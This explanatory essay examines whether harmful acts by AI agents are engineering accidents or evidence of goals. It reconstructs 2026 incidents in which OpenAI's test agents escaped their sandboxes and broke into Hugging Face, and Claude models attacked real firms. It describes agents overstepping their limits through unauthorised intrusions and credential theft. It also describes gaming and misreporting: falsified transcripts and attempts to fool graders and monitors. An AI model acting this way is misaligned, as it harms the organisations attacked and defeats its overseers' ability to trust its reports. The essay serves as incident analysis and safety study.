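# When an experimental AI system goes wrong: engineering accident or agent with a will of its own?

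## What is being asked when people say "accident" or "agent"?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act on a computer. It issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next step. Laboratories test such agents before releasing them. In 2026, agents being tested at several laboratories, including OpenAI in July, broke into real computer systems that nobody had told them to touch. Some observers class these events as engineering accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by faults in design, settings, procedures or oversight that engineers can fix. Others see early signs of systems with goals of their own. They disagree partly about the facts of each case and partly about what "accident" and "agent" mean, a dispute much older than the technology.

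### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician known for *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines, lectured in Chicago on the dangers of automation. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener attacked the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

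Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program at IBM. The simplest game-playing machines score each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and play the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had supplied the list of factors, but the program developed its strategy through play.

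Machines may well act so fast that people understand what they are doing only after they have finished. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he gets no signal about his body's position. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it. A bottle factory set to maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points while destroying the country, if the rules of the game leave out what the country's people care about. Wiener therefore wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

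The bottle factory example doesn't require the machine to have a will. Wiener compared it to the magic in fairy tales, which grants a wish to the letter. His second argument in the same lecture leans further towards a machine with a will. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Clever Greek slaves must often have steered their duller Roman owners, and he expected something similar as machines grew more capable. This argument is weaker, because the Greek slave had wishes before anyone enslaved him, and whether a machine has any is the question in dispute.

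Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of the reply. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote, and it "does not possess a will". He argued that its output contains only what has been put into it, apart from "an infrequent case of malfunctioning". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

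Samuel and Wiener differed more in tone than in substance. Samuel's denial that the machine has a will doesn't refute the bottle factory example, because the bottles pile up precisely when the machine carries out what its owner put in. His phrase "subsidiary intentions" also concedes a good deal, since a program told to win will adopt intermediate aims that nobody listed. Their main disagreement was about foresight. Samuel reasoned that if a person specified the rules, the results belong to that person. Wiener argued that a person can specify every rule and still not know, in time to matter, what the rules will produce. The checkers program supports Wiener here. Samuel had put everything into it, in the sense that he wrote the procedure by which it learned, but that did not enable him to predict its moves.

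Wiener had not always sounded so alarmed. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts an essay he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, in which he warned that machines will do what people ask for and not what they ought to have asked for. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) discussed a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener placed the danger of machines in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and expressly not in an independent will. That description could still sum up the accident view. Samuel found the 1952 paper level-headed and Wiener's later fears largely unjustified.

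### How a present-day agent works

Samuel's assumption that a programmer writes the rules for a machine's behavior doesn't hold for language models, because nobody writes theirs. A language model is a very large mathematical function, with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece. Developers first set the numbers by having the model predict an enormous quantity of human writing and adjusting them whenever it predicts badly, which produces a model that can only continue text.

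Developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser and a file editor. The model produces a passage of reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends all the text back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or steps.

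Suppose someone asks an agent why a website is slow. The agent may list the files on the server, open a log, find an error, change a setting, reload the page, see no improvement and try something else, for fifty rounds or more. The person wrote one sentence, and the model's output determined every step after that, within the limits of the surrounding program. An obstacle does not necessarily end the process. A message refusing access is more text for the model to process, and the next step may be to give up, ask a person or look for a way around the refusal.

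The second stage of training, reinforcement learning, heavily influences which of these happens. Developers give the model tasks that an automatic grader can score. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the grader gives every attempt a score, called the reward. In a common version of the method, the training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average for that task, then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and the steps in below-average attempts less likely. The further a reward is from the average, the larger the adjustment. The procedure uses only the scores, so anything the developers intended but did not build into the grader has no effect.

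In an invented example, a company trains an agent to handle customer complaints and awards one point for every complaint marked "resolved". The model makes eight attempts at a batch of forty complaints. In six of them, it reads the complaints, writes proper answers, and resolves twelve before time runs out. In the other two, it marks all forty as resolved without opening any. The average score is 19, so the attempts with proper answers score 7 points below average and the other two score 21 above. The training update therefore makes the model less likely to read complaints and more likely to close them unread. After enough rounds, the agent gets a perfect score but helps no customers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

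Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover this case, because the grader counted correctly and the training procedure worked as its builders designed it. One could still call this an engineering fault, and it is easy to repair by giving points only for complaints with an answer. But by then the model may have learned a trick with one button, or something that carries over to other work, roughly "find what the grader measures and produce that". Both would have earned the same points, so we can't tell from the scores which one it learned.

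The assigned goal is the task that people gave the system, in this case helping customers. A learned goal is an aim that training has instilled and that the system pursues across tasks, whether or not anyone intended it. Having a will of its own is a stronger condition, which a system meets only if it holds goals across situations and defends them against correction. An agent could have a learned goal and not resist when its developers try to remove it. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, agency requires.

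Nobody can tell what a model is able to do by inspecting its billions of numbers, so laboratories test it. A capability evaluation gives the model tasks of known difficulty and measures how many it completes. Testers usually want to find the upper limit of its abilities, so they may disable its refusals of dangerous requests and give it plenty of time. To test whether it can break into computers, they give it practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from the outside world. The testers are therefore asking the model to carry out an attack and relying on the sandbox to keep it harmless. The sandbox is one part of containment, which is all the technical and organisational barriers that limit what a system can reach and let people stop it, including the staff member who is supposed to be watching.

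What an AI system can do differs from what it tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "propensity" for how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that could undermine human control. An agent that breaks into a practice target on request has shown an ability. If it then moves on to a target outside the sandbox, that is also some evidence about its propensity, but how much depends on its instructions and on whether anything it encountered marked the boundary.

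### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system can still be under control. The complaint-closing agent, for example, is misaligned, but anyone in the office can switch it off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will remain controllable, but that one that does not may remain controllable too, given sufficient safety measures.

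Loss of control generally means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system, but how severe the loss must be is less settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Uuk and colleagues use a lower threshold, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. If an agent spends a weekend inside a stranger's servers before anyone notices, and staff then shut it down in a minute, the weekend arguably meets the lower threshold but plainly does not meet the higher one.

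Some disagreements over whether an incident was a loss of control arise from this difference in threshold. A graded scale avoids them. Uuk and colleagues describe one that Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025, which sorts cases by how severe the effects are and how hard they are to interrupt, regardless of motive. A mild and brief case is a deviation, a severe but brief one is bounded loss of control, and only a severe and persistent one is loss of control in the strict sense.

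Another common division is between passive and active loss of control, which Uuk and colleagues trace to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems, because competitors are doing it or because they have come to trust the systems, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In the active kind, the systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. The Singapore document makes the same distinction, but describes the active kind as systems undermining control measures "in pursuit of their own goals". The 2025 definition of the active kind covers behaviour that somebody designed as well as behaviour that nobody wanted, and it leaves open whose goals the behaviour serves. Under the Singapore wording, we have to decide whether the system has goals before we can say which kind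 of event has taken place.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that most of this literature is wrong to start with control over the AI. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, a person or group must be able to choose and revise goals, cope with disturbances, and keep subordinate goals consistent with higher ones. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Wiener's ataxia patient fails at sensing. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can make people lose control in this sense, without any AI gaining it. The definition is so broad that a firm whose payroll software has crashed has lost some control, and they accept that such losses have been around for a long time. It is therefore not much help in identifying the dangerous cases, but it does make clear that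 AI can cause serious harm without having purposes.

### Three questions in one word

When someone calls a break-in by an AI agent an accident, the word tends to answer three questions together:

1. Did any person intend the outcome?
2. Was the system's behaviour directed at a goal?
3. Can people contain the failure?

Someone who calls an AI failure an "accident" may mean only that nobody intended it. Listeners often also take the word to mean that the system was not pursuing a goal and that engineers have the problem under control. "Rogue agent" suggests that the system was pursuing a goal and that the problem is therefore out of control. Uuk and colleagues study what they call unintentional loss of control, and they explain in a footnote that "unintentional" refers to the humans and not to the AI. The event would still count as unintentional if the system followed a careful plan to resist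 oversight.

Whether anyone intended a failure, whether the behaviour was directed at a goal, and whether people can stop or repair it are separate questions. A maintenance script with a typing error might delete a company's files and then its backups. Nobody intended this and the script had no goal, but the loss is permanent. An agent in a well-sealed sandbox might try forty ways to open a file it has no permission to read, because the file contains the answer to its task. Nobody intended this either, and a technician can end it by closing a window, but the behaviour is directed at something on any ordinary reading, since the agent keeps changing its method to reach the same file.

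People can also cause a loss of control on purpose. The Singapore document includes the deliberate release of highly agentic systems among the routes to it. Someone might, for example, release an agent with instructions to keep itself running and to spread. The agent would be following its instructions, and it might be very hard to stop.

Passive loss of control makes even the question about intention awkward. Suppose a bank hands its lending decisions to an AI system over ten years and lets go of the staff who used to make them. The managers intended every step, but none of them intended to end up unable to take the decisions back. The system did the job it was given throughout, so an investigator would find no misbehaviour.

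Samuel's reply to Wiener seems to answer the question about goals, but he seems to have thought it also settled the question about containment. The maintenance script shows that it does not. Conversely, the agent that made forty attempts has a goal in some sense, but that does not make it dangerous if its containment holds.

The answer to the question about goals can also be "yes" in more than one way. An agent that leaves its sandbox during a test may be pursuing its assigned goal by means its developers would have forbidden had they thought of them. It may be pursuing a learned goal, such as getting a high score by any means. Or it may be defending its own aims against the people running the test, and only this would amount to a will of its own. All three could look the same to someone observing a single run.

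They also call for different evidence. Investigators can usually recover the instructions, messages and settings that show whether a person intended the outcome. To judge whether people could contain the failure, they can look at how long the agent ran before anyone noticed and what happened when people tried to stop it. It is harder to establish whether the system was pursuing a goal. When Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, they found repeated demonstrations of what looked like strategic deception, but rated the evidence as only weakly supportive. This was in part because the experiments did not settle whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching a pattern that an artificial prompt had set up. Much more capable models have appeared since then, but greater capability does not remove the difficulty. Attributing a goal to a system requires knowing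 what it would have done if the task, the obstacles or the instructions had been different, and an incident log records only what it did.

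## What did OpenAI's test agents do in July 2026?

Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. They spent a weekend inside its servers. The record of the break-in is unusually full because OpenAI had kept the agents' chains of thought as well as their actions, so investigators could read the reasons the agents wrote down along the way.

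Most of what the public knows comes from two documents published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI that includes a dated chronology. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports on an outside inquiry by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The test and the package store

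OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task gives the agent a program with one specified weakness, which it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other route would fail. As is common in capability tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products.

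The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But agents need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach a package store, an internal service that fetches programs from the public internet and keeps copies. All the agents shared this store, and its makers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another.

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

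### Notes, an alert and an outage

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to get out through the package store, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent was missing a protein database file. It thought another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its chain of thought, it judged that this was unlikely to work. But from the next day, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, using the store as a message board.

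The agents could leave notes without breaking into anything, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write files to the store. But by 26 May agents were exploiting a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly using information from the board, and on 26 June some of them gained administrator rights over the store. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more frequent during training.

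People at OpenAI saw some of this as it happened. Around 26 May an internal team observed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice.

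On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. The next day responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the store offline, closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and started a fresh copy. This erased the message board as a side effect. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know that it existed or why communication between agents mattered.

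Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and METR reports that researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. The attack came from these later runs, so stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented it. If the responders' finding had reached the people who approved the restart, they would have known that agents had been communicating through the store for weeks and that rebuilding it might not end the communication. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents would have been hard to stop in June. OpenAI's own judgment varies slightly between documents. Its technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

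### From a request for help to an attack

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt store. (All times are in UTC.) By late afternoon some were leaving one another messages again. The most important board appeared at about 23:00. An agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, had concluded that the weakness it was supposed to use could not produce the flag. It had also noticed other agents using the same store, so it posted a request for ideas. One of the agents that joined in wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

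The agents worked out from public material how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the correct answer to any task. This took them under four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But the agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that the grader would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted the computed answer and received full marks.

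The agents spent days trying to make a cheat look honest. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record showed that it had already seen the computed flag. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they had to attack. Others tried to falsify the records of their runs or interfere with the grading.

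Several of these projects needed volunteers who would put their own tasks at risk. For example, to find out how the grader worked, an agent could leave behind a script that reported to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The agent gained nothing from this, so recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out or whose records were already poisoned. One recruit that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

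On 9 July PHASEONE10841 found that Hugging Face held a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return data that should have been private. After another agent reproduced this, hundreds of agents abandoned their other projects and joined in. At about 16:00 one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

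From there, OpenAI reports, the agents gained administrative access to several clusters, or groups of connected machines, in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers, collected internal passwords and keys, and downloaded private datasets and four private code repositories. They also took over a test application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part.

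At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know which one. The others carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Their recorded reactions were fairly muted. One agent attributed the refusals to maintenance or overload and decided to wait. Another noted that its credential no longer worked and posted a message to tell the others.

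### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise. The company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end". The company had reported the incident to law enforcement and had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

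To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used a model whose weights anyone can download, running it on its own machines. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, but supposed it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open one. To Hugging Face, the attack looked like the work of a criminal with good tools. Its investigators could not have learned from the intruders' actions alone that nobody had ordered them.

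OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents were still running. They had turned back to the company's internal systems after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. That day a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials, and within six hours OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event.

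On 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face ended the attack, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". The disclosure does not use the word "rogue", but the next day Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster, published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). In the statement quoted there, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred only to "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". By 24 July AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and Fortune (2026) quoted one of their questions: "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

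### How METR and Redwood investigated

OpenAI let outside researchers look for an answer. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The repeat visits changed the findings a good deal. The investigators started the first visit with about 80 transcripts, each a record of everything one agent reasoned and did. They ended it with about 285, then discovered that these covered only a minority of the activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To see how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each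 to its author. They found the exact action that had written the message in 93 cases and the likely author in six more. They learned only after this check that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not read them in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR reported that the analysis agents missed data, made up some differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would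 have noticed.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first notes in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The limits also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI had responded. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

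OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, apart from what it notes in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also says that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were affected by its concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

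About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The first two figures are the most reliable because they depend mostly on simple searches of the data. An AI classifier that read the transcripts produced the third figure and most of METR's findings about what the agents were thinking, so these deserve more caution.

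The falsified transcripts pose a different problem because they are part of the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, recorded false results for some commands. An agent would appear to run one command while something else happened. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique and saw no case in which an agent had used it to fake a whole solution. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. However, METR found the false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read some other record, but METR guesses that a grader checking for cheats would have read transcripts much like the ones METR received.

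### What the agents wrote about their reasons

METR describes what the agents "believed" and what "motivated" them, based mainly on their chain of thought. This evidence does not settle whether the model had beliefs or motives in any fuller sense.

Most of the agents on the board seem to have been stuck. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of these may be solvable, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs in the test cannot be broken into by the specified route. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board. This suggests that agents turned to the board after the legitimate routes had failed. PHASEONE10841, for example, spent hours on its task before it asked for help.

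The agents also recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the agents took Hugging Face for another practice target. But recognising the limit rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that paused because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure. When a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and proceeded.

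A few agents refused. METR describes one that noticed malicious uploads to Hugging Face and decided to avoid them. OpenAI quotes others, including one that saw what the board was doing and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." There were also partial refusals. In one case, an agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, using an email account it had reached through the hacked application at Modal, and asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent that vetoed this as social engineering had itself posted the stolen credentials and found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

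The evidence that the agents meant to deceive is stronger for automated systems than for people. Agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's. At least a fifth of those in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, the tampering was meant to fool the automated grader. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak, and the clearest examples were aimed at Hugging Face, such as the malicious code with the harmless description. The agents also did not try to hide their chains of thought from the grader, although these described the cheating openly.

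On the other hand, no agent told a human what was going on. In its search, METR found between three and six that considered doing so. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user." and did not look for another way to report. So the record does not show that the agents conspired against the people who ran them, or that they saw themselves as answerable to those people. They mostly turned to the board for permission and approval.

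### Where the two accounts of motive differ

OpenAI first said in July that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. The technical report in August gave the same explanation and classed the attack as reward hacking by stealing solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and that getting the answer keys was secondary.

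METR's figures come from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An analysis agent labelled each transcript with every reason it could find:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
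| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent had both of the top two reasons, so these counts barely distinguish between them. When the analysis agent had to choose one primary motive, it chose the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's successful attempt would show both how to solve a task and what the grader accepts.

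METR's account still fits the circumstances better. The agents already had a way to compute the flag, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so there was no answer left for them to steal. They believed they still needed a way to get a cheated answer past the grader. OpenAI nearly concedes this in its own summary. It still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", but it also reports that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of their beliefs about the grader, days after they had obtained the correct flag.

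In METR's version, the agents were like a student who already has the answers and breaks into the examiner's office to find out how to avoid being caught. A student who steals the answer sheet is after the same mark, and both count as reward hacking. But METR's version also includes an intention to mislead the grader, even though the check the agents feared did not exist and they were thinking of a program, not a person.

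Neither version fully explains why some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. An agent that wants only a high score on its own task has no reason to ruin its run so that other agents can learn about the grader. Many of the agents that volunteered thought they were poisoned and had little to lose, which partly explains their behaviour. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One of them wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." An OpenAI researcher told METR that this might be because the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain settings, but the cause of the behaviour in training was one of the subjects METR had agreed not to investigate.

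## How do the incidents at other laboratories differ?

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted other developers to review their own test records. On 23 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which a model had reached the internet. It found some that day and halted all such tests. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

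Anthropic did not say how many of the other runs had reached the internet, so the figure of six in 141,006 does not measure how often Claude misbehaves once it is online.

The models were playing capture-the-flag, in which an agent must break into a machine to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, an outside firm that builds security tests, had supplied the scenarios. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Claude found the internet connection already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandboxes, and their instructions ruled out other routes to the flag.

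The wording of the prompts mattered too. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment but doesn't forbid using the internet. A model that finds the description false can conclude that somebody has made a mistake, or that the internet connection is part of the simulation. Only the second conclusion lets it continue while believing it is doing nothing wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic asked its testing partners to write such boundaries as instructions instead.

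### Three models on the real internet

Any comparison of the three models relies heavily on their chains of thought, so the caution about METR's findings applies here too. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of these incidents, uses verbs such as "believed" only to report what a reasoning trace contains.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, had to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it attacked the practice target for about 1,800 steps without success, then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with nearly the same name. The model noted that it had found a real website with real users, then downloaded their data, read chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped when the server no longer responded. In all four runs the model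 eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

To get its flag, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account and assumed that getting one required a phone number, so it looked for free numbers and then for money to buy one. It eventually found an email service that worked and published the package. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

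Early in the run, Mythos 5 had nearly recognised that the registry was real. It wrote that the registry's defences smelled like "the REAL internet", and in the next step that an attack on the real registry would be "NOT okay". But in the same passage it persuaded itself that the registry was not real. According to Anthropic, it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the calendar date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. (A model's training data ends before the model is put to use, so a correct date can look like one in the future.) When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters.

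The third model was an internal research model. Partway through its task, the test environment automatically shut down its practice target after 24 hours. The model went looking for the target, reached the public internet, and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it came across the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

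The incidents at Anthropic give little support to the idea that more capable models are quicker to stop. In July Anthropic took some encouragement from the fact that the newest model, a research model, was the only one to recognise a real target and stop unprompted. It called this pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic replayed the research model from about the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable, had behaved worst of all.

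### An operational failure?

In its July disclosure, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it granted that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. (The harness is the program and environment around the model.) It argued that the models had been told in their prompt that there was no internet access, so they mistook real systems for simulated ones, "arguably reasonably", and carried on with their task. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own.

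A false belief that the target was simulated can't excuse Opus 4.7, because the model wrote down that the target was real. The remaining excuse is that it was mistaken about what it was allowed to do, and there is some evidence for this. When Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When it was asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had none. So the model could work out the right answer, but it had not checked without being prompted. A human security tester who came across a live business with the client's name would be expected to ring the client before going further.

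The misconfiguration explains how Opus 4.7 reached the company but not why it continued once it was there. Its conduct there was misaligned, even though it was still looking for the flag it had been sent to find. The July label "operational failure" combined two claims, that no model had a goal of its own and that the fault lay mainly in the test environment. The first still holds in the Opus 4.7 case, but the second looks much weaker.

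Anthropic soon moved the same way, writing on 31 August that it did not consider the incidents "operational issues alone". On 9 September it published a long assessment that named two alignment failures. "Biased reasoning" means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify one's own actions. "Recklessness" is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. One test illustrates biased reasoning. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps.

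Anthropic also withdrew part of its July reasoning. It regretted drawing firm conclusions about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It was now most worried about Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 had at least acknowledged what it was attacking, and in replays it mostly held back when the researchers added signs that it lacked permission. The revision made Anthropic's own product look worse, which is a reason to give it more weight than the July version.

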